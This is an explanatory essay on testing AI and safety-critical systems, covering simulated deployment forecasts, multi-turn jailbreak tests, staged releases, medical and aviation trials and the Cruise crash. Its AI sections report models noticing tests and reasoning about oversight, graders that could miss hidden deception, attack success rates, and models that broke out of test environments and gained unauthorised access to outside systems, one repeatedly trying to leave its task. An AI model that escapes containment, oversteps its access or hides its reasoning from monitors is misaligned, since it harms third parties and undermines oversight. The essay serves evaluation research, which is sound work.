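Simulated conversations looked much more like real use to GPT-5.2 than ordinary tests did. It classified 5.12 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.38 percent for real ones, and it reasoned about oversight in 0.076 percent, compared with 0.12 percent in real use. A reply below the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that the simulated rates were lower because models tend to mention tests when something unexpected happens, such as a tool error, and this affects real use more.

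However, in this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In an actual forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and a new model might notice that it did not write them. The similar rates for GPT-5.2 do not rule this out.

The method is an open-loop test, in which the new model writes one reply and the simulation stops before the user can respond. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. This finding may hold for average rates but not for conversations in which a user keeps changing tactics until the model complies.

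The method is also likely to miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10 percent chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest a correction similar to importance sampling, but this would not help if a new model has a new tool, because no old conversation will contain a request to use it.

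The forecasts also depend on the graders' accuracy. When checking for misaligned behaviour, the graders read the model's chain of thought, so they could miss deception if future models reason less openly.

Outsiders don't have access to the chain of thought or the private conversations, so the researchers repeated the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. The simulations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An outside auditor could use such results to look for large problems, but would have to rely on the developer for anything more precise.

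### Tests of whole conversations

A model that responds safely to one message may still respond unsafely later in the conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that open-source models gave safe first replies 85 to 100 percent of the time but that failures emerged under sustained pressure.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 commercial models by the network company Cisco. Attackers got Google's Gemini 3 Pro to misbehave about 18 percent of the time with single prompts, and 73 percent of the time when they could respond to its answers. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in the longer exchanges, about 8 percent. A buyer who compared only single-prompt scores could therefore choose a model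 that is more vulnerable to longer attacks. The results also depended on settings, as switching on reasoning mode in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the 88 percent success rate of the longer attacks.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommended testing complete conversations. According to Business Standard, a second language model plays the user and responds to each answer, so the conversation can develop differently every time. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. In one example, a user presents a romance scam step by step as a search for a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, but together they suggest a plan to exploit vulnerable people.

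If one inappropriate reply means the whole conversation fails, the share of conversations that fail can be much higher than the share of replies that are inappropriate. Suppose a model gives 20 replies in each of 100 conversations, and 20 of the 2,000 replies (1 percent) are inappropriate. If all 20 occur in one conversation, 1 percent of conversations fail, but if each occurs in a different conversation, 20 percent fail. OpenAI forecasts rates per reply, so its forecasts do not show how many users will encounter a problem at some point in a conversation.

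The paper also warns against using refusals as a measure of safety. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model would score well on a test that counts refusals but fail to direct someone in crisis to human help. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. In Anthropic's own single-message tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of messages that involved clear risk and refused 0.075 percent of harmless requests. Anthropic tests longer conversations separately because a model's behaviour sometimes changes as the user reveals more.

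Simulated users may not behave as real people would. Anthropic calls them "useful but imperfect" in its guidance and recommends checking them against real patterns of use. However, they can react to the model's responses, which the real users in OpenAI's replayed conversations cannot do. Replay is therefore better for estimating how often a model misbehaves, while simulated users are better for testing whether a persistent user can make it misbehave.

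### Agents, tools and containment

Testing is harder when a model acts as an agent. A single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, such as opening files, running programs and contacting other computers, and the results depend on the state of the systems involved at the time. Developers can rarely reconstruct that state completely. They could test the new model on live systems instead, but it might then leak data or damage files.

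Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with a coding agent. The imitating model had access to the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only connections to network services. To check its realism, they showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The third model picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

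GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often in simulations of its own tasks as it had in reality. This is promising, but GPT-5.4 did both the imitating and the judging, and a more capable model might spot differences that it missed. The simulations also used only tasks for which OpenAI had saved all the code. An agent that books travel or manages a company's accounts would depend on outside systems that are harder to copy.

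Containment can fail in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This led Anthropic to review its own security tests, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

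Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in tests from the same outside partner. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected the models to the real internet. The models also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in its released products, so the incidents do not show how often a released model would do the same.

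In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 apparently mistook a real organisation's machine for part of the exercise. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model had tried eight times to leave the task. It considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated party in only 1 percent of its reasoning blocks. The model's belief that it was in a test seems to have made it less careful with a real system, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave well only during tests. Telling a model that nothing in a test is real may therefore make a containment failure more dangerous.

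Anthropic responded by strengthening its test environments. Ryan reports that the company paused many tests that give models internet access and began real-time monitoring of web-search tests that still need a connection. It also agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate all four incidents independently.

These changes make testing safer but also remove some of the evidence. A test without internet access cannot show what an agent would do on the open internet, and an imitation of the internet provides only part of that evidence. A developer that gives a model less access in testing than it will have after release needs to either find other evidence or release the model with similar restrictions at first.

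Testers also have to check that the isolation works. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 transcripts that it believed could involve internet access, but missed a group that did have access, including the January incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. Checking the connection before a test takes much less work and can prevent the harm as well as find it.

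## Trials with the people who will use the system

A test without the people who will use a system covers only part of it, because those people decide much of what the system receives and what happens to its output. A patient chooses which symptoms to mention, a nurse takes the photograph that a program analyzes, and a pilot decides which of several alarms to deal with first. Simulated users can respond to a chatbot, but they may not make the mistakes that real people make.

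A less accurate system can therefore produce better results. Suppose chatbot A names the right illness in 95 percent of cases when it receives a full description. Real users leave out symptoms, so it succeeds only 72 percent as often with them, and they accept the right answer half the time. The share of users who end up with the right answer is

0.95 × 0.72 × 0.50 = 34%

Chatbot B names the right illness in only 80 percent of full descriptions, but it asks about missing symptoms and gives one clear recommendation. With real users it succeeds 90 percent as often, and they accept the right answer 80 percent of the time:

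0.80 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 58%

A benchmark that uses full descriptions would rank chatbot A above chatbot B. B is invented, but A's figures are close to those from a trial of real chatbots.

### Members of the public using medical chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

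The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another language model played the user.

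| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people who used models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people who used models named one, those odds put the control group at about 47 percent. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the models with helping a third of their users.

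Users often gave the models incomplete information. The three models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, well below their success rate when given the full scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Users were also poor at picking out the correct conditions from the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.21 per conversation and were correct only 34 percent of the time. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

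Doctors deal with incomplete descriptions by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis the doctor made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final one. The paper proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions before it gives advice. A benchmark that supplies all the facts at the start cannot measure this.

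Bean and colleagues selected 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions as the scenarios, and the models' scores on them were largely uncorrelated with how well users did in each scenario. In several cases the model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 percent of its users succeeded. Simulated users did not predict people's results much better. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, simulated users chose the right course of action either every time or never, whereas people varied. Their success in naming conditions was also unrelated to people's. These results support Anthropic's advice to check simulated users against real use, at least for tasks like this.

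The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better with users, but not necessarily. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases. The best model answered 74 percent correctly, and newer models were no better overall. The models were tested without users, so the results don't show how well people would do with them.

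### Retinopathy screening in Thai clinics

An earlier field study found a different problem, which was that users could not supply the inputs the system needed. Google had built the system to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs. Google's system was more than 90 percent accurate and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

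*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) draws on observations of and interviews with nurses in 11 clinics who used Google's AI to screen patients for diabetic blindness. The test lasted eight months, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* describes what went wrong. To protect its accuracy, the system rejected images below a certain quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also delayed results, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients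 in two hours.

An accuracy figure for the images that a program accepts does not count the ones it rejects. If the program rejects 200 of 1,000 images and reads 95 percent of the rest correctly, it gives a correct result for 760, or 76 percent. A developer could raise the 95 percent figure by making the program reject more images, but the clinics would be worse off.

The program read live images well. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai screening sites. The program detected 91.4 percent of the cases that threatened sight, compared with 84.8 percent for the specialists who checked its work, and raised about as many false alarms. But 31.5 percent of patients got a referral, some because the image was unreadable. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020) argues that nurses and patients knew enough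 about the clinics to have prevented the oversights. If so, watching nurses take photographs for a few days might have revealed the problem before any trial.

### The pilots that Boeing expected

Boeing tested its 737 MAX airliner with pilots, but left out much of what made their task difficult. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both carried MCAS, conventional software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

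*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, examines how Boeing had assessed this danger. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the tail, correct it immediately and follow a memorised procedure. It therefore classified the hazard as "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and this classification determined how strict the safety requirements were.

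Boeing had pilots assess the hazard of unintended tail movement in a flight simulator. The engineers moved the tail surface directly, without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement, so the pilots had only the movement and its effects to interpret. In the accidents, the same fault also made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off alerts about speed and altitude. The crews had to interpret several warnings at once, most of which did not point to the tail.

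Three crews met the fault in flight, and each responded differently. The first crew, flying the aircraft later lost in the first accident, eventually switched off the motor that moves the tail surface. They switched it back on, switched it off again when the problem returned, and landed safely. The second crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes before losing control. The third apparently switched off the motor, but the nose was still so far down that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The motor was apparently switched back on when MCAS activated for the last time. A test that happened to use a crew like the first would have supported Boeing's assumption.

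The NTSB found that US guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts. It recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts that a fault could trigger, and that the regulator develop validated methods for testing those assumptions. A developer who counts on a doctor to catch a program's mistakes makes a similar assumption. Testing it requires showing the doctor those mistakes among the distractions of an ordinary shift.

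### A large trial of AI in breast screening

Users can also make good use of an imperfect program. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested a workflow in which a program, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists look for signs of cancer. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the program alone correctly classifies only about half of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between a woman's clear screening result and her next screening.

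The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this workflow or to standard double reading. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis that *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
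|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44 percent fewer readings. This was the main reason to worry about interval cancers, since a second radiologist might have found cancers that the first missed.

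The researchers had planned to test for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. They set the limit at 20 percent more interval cancers. The measured rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the workflow narrowly passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases". The counts were lower, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

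The higher detection rate is stronger evidence of benefit, but screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm, and these raise the rate without helping anyone. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit. A clear fall in interval cancers would be more convincing, but the trial was too small to show one.

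### What randomisation adds

A retrospective study runs a program on stored cases with known outcomes. Such studies are quick and can be large. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's program read 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services and found 54.1 percent of the cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first radiologist. When the researchers simulated replacing the second radiologist with the program, detection rose by 17.7 percent.

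But the radiologists in those records had worked without the program, so the records cannot show whether they would have trusted a wrong score, dismissed a right one, or looked less carefully because the program had already checked the image. In a trial, radiologists make real decisions with the program's output in front of them, so its results include these reactions.

Randomisation makes the comparison fair. Suppose a hospital introduces a program in the same month as a better scanner, and detection rises by 20 percent. Nobody can tell how much of the rise is due to the program. If the hospital instead randomly chooses which women's images go through the program, both groups are scanned on the same machine and are likely to be similar even in ways that nobody recorded, such as family history. Any systematic difference in outcomes must then come from the workflow.

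### How many users, sites and weeks

The number of participants depends on how common the outcome is and how small a difference the testers want to detect. To compare two proportions, p₁ and p₂, with 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

participants. If 40 percent of people choose correctly without a chatbot and 50 percent with it, each group needs about 385. If the improvement is only 5 points, each needs about 1,530. For a fall in interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, each needs about 590,000, more than ten times as many as MASAI had.

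Smaller trials can still show whether a workflow is practical. Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) describes a study of a Google chatbot that questioned 98 patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety. By the 3/n rule, such stops could be necessary in up to about 3 percent of conversations. Doctors returned questionnaires for only 60 of the 98 visits. They had read the chatbot's report before 44 visits and found it helpful in preparing for 33 of those. Google has since begun a nationwide trial that compares visits with and without the chatbot, according to Portfolio's *Meglepő klinikai vizsgálat* (2026).

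More patients at the same site add less information than patients at new sites, because patients at one clinic share its staff, cameras and internet connection. To estimate average performance across clinics, statisticians divide the number of patients by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clinics. If ρ is 0.05, then 1,000 patients in 10 clinics provide as much information as 168 independent patients. Spread over 50 clinics, they are worth 513. Test cases can have the same problem. The chatbot trial had 1,298 participants but only ten scenarios, so it gives a much better idea of how people vary than of how illnesses do.

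A trial should last long enough for users to form habits, though no fixed number of weeks suits every system. Staff may check every result in the first week and hardly any after three months without an obvious mistake. They may also learn to ignore alarms if most are false, as about seven in eight were with Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan. Measuring over-trust takes time because it requires cases in which the program is wrong. If the program errs in 2 percent of cases, a user who sees 50 cases a week will meet one error a week on average. After ten weeks, a trial with 20 users would have about 200 errors, enough to see whether users accept more of them over time.

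### Why results may not transfer

The Thai clinics' results understandably differed from a laboratory's, but even well-equipped sites differ. When Google tested its mammography program in a silent trial at 12 sites, the images differed so much from earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the score at which the program flagged a case.

Results also depend on how a site already works. MASAI compared its workflow with having two radiologists read each mammogram. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the AI-STREAM study found that AI support raised detection by 13.8 percent, but there was no second reading to eliminate. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined these two studies with a third, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. It calculated an average effect but advised readers not to use that average, because the studies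 were designed to answer different questions.

Results can also differ between groups of users. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model got 77.5 percent of diagnoses correct, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. But *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a 2024 trial in which a model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although it did well alone. The students may have benefited more because they knew enough to describe a case fully but too little to solve it themselves. The two trials also used different cases, so this explanation is only a guess. Neither result would be a safe basis for giving the model to patients.

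### Systems that change faster than trials

Many developers object that a trial outlasts the version it tests. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. It used version 1.7 of Transpara, and the maker has since released version 2.1. Waiting also delays any benefit. At MASAI's detection rates, screening 100,000 women without AI would miss about 140 cancers that the new workflow would find. But nobody could have known this before the trial, and the chatbot trial shows that a promising system can leave its users no better off.

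One option is to trial the workflow and treat the program as a replaceable part. MASAI tested a workflow in which a score determined whether radiologists read an examination once or twice. A new version could replace the old one if it sorts cancers at least as well and sends a similar number of women to a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* provides part of this evidence. Version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 percent for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the two versions were almost equal, at 44.5 and 45.0 percent. This approach assumes that radiologists will treat the new scores as they did the old ones, but they might not if the new version makes unfamiliar kinds of mistakes.

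Adaptive designs can shorten the trial. The testers decide in advance how they will change the trial as results arrive, for example by dropping the worst of three versions after 200 users each, or adding a new version while the control group continues. As in the mileage tests, each extra look at the results raises the chance of a false positive, so testers who look twice might require significance at the 2.9 percent level each time instead of the usual 5 percent. Adaptive designs work best when outcomes arrive quickly, as when a chatbot user makes a decision within minutes. Researchers must wait up to two years for an interval cancer to appear. In an earlier safety analysis of MASAI's first 80,033 women, they could show that detection had not declined but could not yet determine the effect on interval cancers.

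Developers can also limit retesting to what a change affects. For a mammography program, this might work as follows:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Faster computer | Whether the scores are identical |
| Retrained network with the same 1–10 score | Stored mammograms, and the share of women with each score |
| New way of marking suspicious areas | A short trial with radiologists |
| No radiologist for the lowest scores | A new randomised trial |

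This is harder with a language model, because one update can change its knowledge, its questions and how confident it sounds. A developer can rarely be sure that users will respond to the new version as they did to the old one, so most large updates need another trial with people.

Such a trial can be quick. Bean and colleagues collected all 2,400 responses in under eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. Analysis, writing and review took up most of the time before publication in 2026, but a developer need not complete these before using the results. A repeat with only the new version and a control group would need half as many responses. Staff and software would add to the cost, but a developer that updates a medical chatbot every few months could afford to run a trial for each update. Trials that use written scenarios cannot show what happens to sick people.

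## Limited release as a continuation of testing

A developer who wants to know how a medical chatbot affects sick people eventually has to let sick people use it. Many developers do this in stages and treat each stage as a further test. They may begin with a silent trial, then operate the system under supervision, release it to a few users or places, and gradually expand the release. Each stage can reveal faults that the previous one could not, but it usually exposes more people to the system's mistakes.

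### Silent trials

A hospital might run a sepsis program on every patient's record for three months without showing anyone the alerts, so that wrong alerts harm nobody. The hospital would learn how many alerts the program would raise each day, how many of the flagged patients develop sepsis, and how often missing data stop the program from working. Google's silent trial in breast screening showed that its program needed a different threshold at the new sites.

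A silent trial cannot show how the world would react to the system's actions, such as whether nurses would act on the alerts or learn to ignore them. The hospital may also count some correct warnings as false, because a patient whom doctors treat early on their own initiative may never develop sepsis.

A silent trial is an open-loop test, so these limits matter more for a system that takes many actions in a row. If a driving program would brake and the person at the wheel does not, engineers learn that the two disagreed, but not whether a vehicle behind would have stopped in time. Similarly, if nobody runs the first command an AI agent proposes, the agent never receives the result, so the trial cannot test what it would do next.

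### Supervised operation

A supervised system controls the car, but a trained person can overrule it. Other road users now respond to the system's driving, but when the supervisor intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

Developers often count these interventions, which the car industry calls disengagements. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous errors in 100,000 miles and the safety driver corrects 99 of them, leaving one crash. Engineers then improve the car until it makes 10 errors over the same distance. The driver now has little to do, pays less attention and corrects 9, so there is still one crash. Disengagements have fallen from 99 to 9, but the supervised car is no safer. Without the driver, the improved car would crash 10 times over that distance instead of once.

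Disengagements can also fall when the car has not improved. If the driver of the original car became careless and corrected only 50 of its 100 errors, disengagements would fall by half and crashes would rise to 50. Zhao and colleagues warned in 2019 that better software can weaken a driver's ability to intervene by affecting trust and awareness of the road. They considered it wrong, and potentially dangerous, to treat disengagements per mile as a measure of safety. A company judged on this figure has a reason to reduce disengagements instead of crashes.

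### Small releases and the arithmetic of exposure

When the supervisor leaves, the developer can still limit the harm by limiting how much the system is used:

expected harm = failure rate × exposure × harm per failure

Suppose a new version of a driverless taxi crashes once in 10,000 trips and each crash injures one person, but nobody knows the crash rate yet. The company runs 100,000 trips a day and needs two days to recognise a problem and withdraw the new version. If the whole fleet uses it, the expected number of injuries over those two days is 0.0001 × 200,000 × 1 = 20. If only 1 percent of trips use it, the expected number is 0.2.

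The small release also produces evidence more slowly. At 1,000 trips a day, the first crash comes after ten days on average, and there is about a 50 percent chance (e^−0.7) that a week passes without one. The company might then expand with the fault still undetected. Revealing the fault takes as many trips in a small release as in a large one, but fewer people are hurt in the small one between the first sign of trouble and the withdrawal. The length of a stage should therefore depend on the number of trips. For a 95 percent chance of at least one crash, this company would need about 30,000 trips, which would take a month at 1 percent.

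A small release also misses problems that appear only at scale. For example, 20 taxis that lose their connection together can block a neighbourhood, while a single stalled taxi blocks only a lane. Expansion reveals such problems, but a bad result in a new place may not show in the overall figures. If a company has run a million trips in its old cities and 10,000 in a new one where crashes are ten times as frequent, its overall crash rate rises by only about 9 percent, so it has to report the new city separately to notice the problem.

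### The bootstrapping argument

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculated how fast a developer can expand while keeping the risk below a chosen limit. They ask how likely the fleet is to have an accident in the next period, rather than whether a car's accident rate is acceptable over its whole life. If the next period passes safely, it becomes evidence for allowing a longer one.

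The idea had already appeared in aviation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that test flights before certification might number only 1,000, while the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights. But at first a certifier needs confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in, say, the next six months.

The calculation starts with the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. If it does have one, nobody knows how often it causes accidents, so Bishop and colleagues assume the rate that gives the most pessimistic forecast. Suppose a developer is 92 percent sure that there is no such fault and wants to operate for five times as long as it has so far. The worst case is then a faulty system that had about a 70 percent chance of getting this far without an accident. A much worse system would probably have failed already, and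 a much better one would probably survive the next period too. After the safe start, the chance that the system is faulty is

0.08 × 0.70 / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.70) = 5.7%

and the chance that a faulty system has an accident in the next period is

1 − 0.70^5 = 83%

Multiplying the two gives an accident risk of just under 5 percent. A developer with 100 safe vehicle-months can therefore be 95 percent confident that the next 500 will also be safe. Bishop and colleagues call this 500-month span the confidence horizon. The table gives the prior confidence needed for other horizons.

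| Length of the next period, compared with past operation | For 90% confidence in no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 times | 0.9% | 7% | 53% |
| 1 time | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A developer with almost no prior confidence in a system's safety can justify only a tiny extension of its operation. To justify operating it for 100 times as long as before, the developer must have been almost as confident at the start as it wants to be now, so the safe operation has added very little to its confidence.

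The horizon is an amount of operation, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. Five vehicles running for two years accumulate 120 vehicle-months, which supports another 600 vehicle-months at 95 percent confidence. The same five vehicles would take ten years to use up those 600 vehicle-months, but if the company adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use them up in about ten months. If the company adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon does not fall below about 15 months.

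For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues give a more cautious example, in which the developer is 80 percent sure beforehand that the car has no dangerous fault and accepts a 10 percent risk of an accident at each step. The developer runs one car for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. If there are no accidents, those 13 vehicle-months support another 39, or 4.3 months with nine cars. If the initial 80 percent estimate is right, the chance of an accident over all the steps together is at most 20 percent.

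### What the argument assumes

The result is only as reliable as the prior confidence, which has to come from earlier tests and analysis. If the right figure in the last example was 50 percent, the worst-case risk of a step that triples past operation is about 30 percent instead of 10. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as reminders of how badly such assessments can be wrong. The chance of such errors is also a reason to take small steps. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) summarises their view that bootstrapping is inevitable because safety claims made before operation have a non-negligible chance of being wrong.

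The simple calculation also assumes that the system may have no dangerous fault at all. This is plausible for a self-moving crane in a factory, whose safety monitor can be simple enough to verify thoroughly, but not for a car in city traffic. The car's developer can at best be fairly sure that its accident rate is very low, for example below one per 100 million kilometres. At that rate, a fleet that drives 100 vehicle-months of 10,000 kilometres each has only a 1 percent chance of an accident, so treating the cars as faultless introduces little error. The approximation fails over the billions of kilometres that a mass-market fleet drives. The method in this form can therefore guide the growth of a test fleet but cannot justify selling the car to millions of people.

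Using past operation to predict future safety also assumes that future operation will be similar. A single test car cannot sample all the regions where a later fleet will drive, and safe driving in summer is weak evidence of safety in winter. Any significant change to the car also breaks this assumption, unless the developer can show that the change has not made the car less safe.

Finally, the method covers only operation without accidents, and one accident destroys the confidence built up before it. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on. If a car is supposed to have fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 would be alarming. But a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will have accidents eventually, and the method does not yet show what to conclude from the first few.

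### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mainly by General Motors, expanded in stages. It began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021, started charging for them in June 2022 and obtained permits for Phoenix in September 2022. These dates come from the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before one was involved in injuring a pedestrian. By the 3/n rule, that record was compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6 such injuries per million miles.

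On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody on board. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software was designed to pull over after a collision, so about a twentieth of a second later the car began to move again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the car's errors. The car tracked both the woman and the other vehicle but did not account for a possible collision between them. After they collided, it tracked her only intermittently. It could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but it did not command braking until 0.25 seconds before impact. It then misclassified the impact as a side collision. Remote staff connected within five seconds,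 but by then the car was already moving again.

Koopman argues that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and that Cruise had removed its drivers too early. Cruise had warnings before the dragging, as its cars had repeatedly obstructed emergency crews and blocked traffic, and in August one had collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then asked the company to scale back operations. Koopman's shorter article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), also suggests that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for remote confirmation before moving.

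A safety driver might have protected the woman by intervening, but this might also have hidden the fault, since nobody would have seen the car pull over with her underneath. To find such faults, it is better to simulate what the car would have done after each intervention than to remove the driver.

Whether a safety record is clean also depends on which incidents the developer counts as failures. Cruise had a long run without a pedestrian injury, but it did have dangerous incidents. Bishop and colleagues would ideally count potential accidents too, though they note that only serious ones may be reliably recorded. If Cruise had counted every obstructed ambulance or fire engine as a failure, it could not have used the bootstrapping argument to justify expansion.

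Staged release also depends on someone stopping it after a serious failure. Cruise kept its fleet running, and its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event". More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met with officials the next day. In most of those meetings, Cruise tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash.

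Cruise then recalled 950 cars. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

### CrowdStrike's update

CrowdStrike makes software that detects attacks on computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent a small configuration file to its customers' Windows machines, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. The faulty software was conventional, but the same release process would have been just as dangerous for an AI model.

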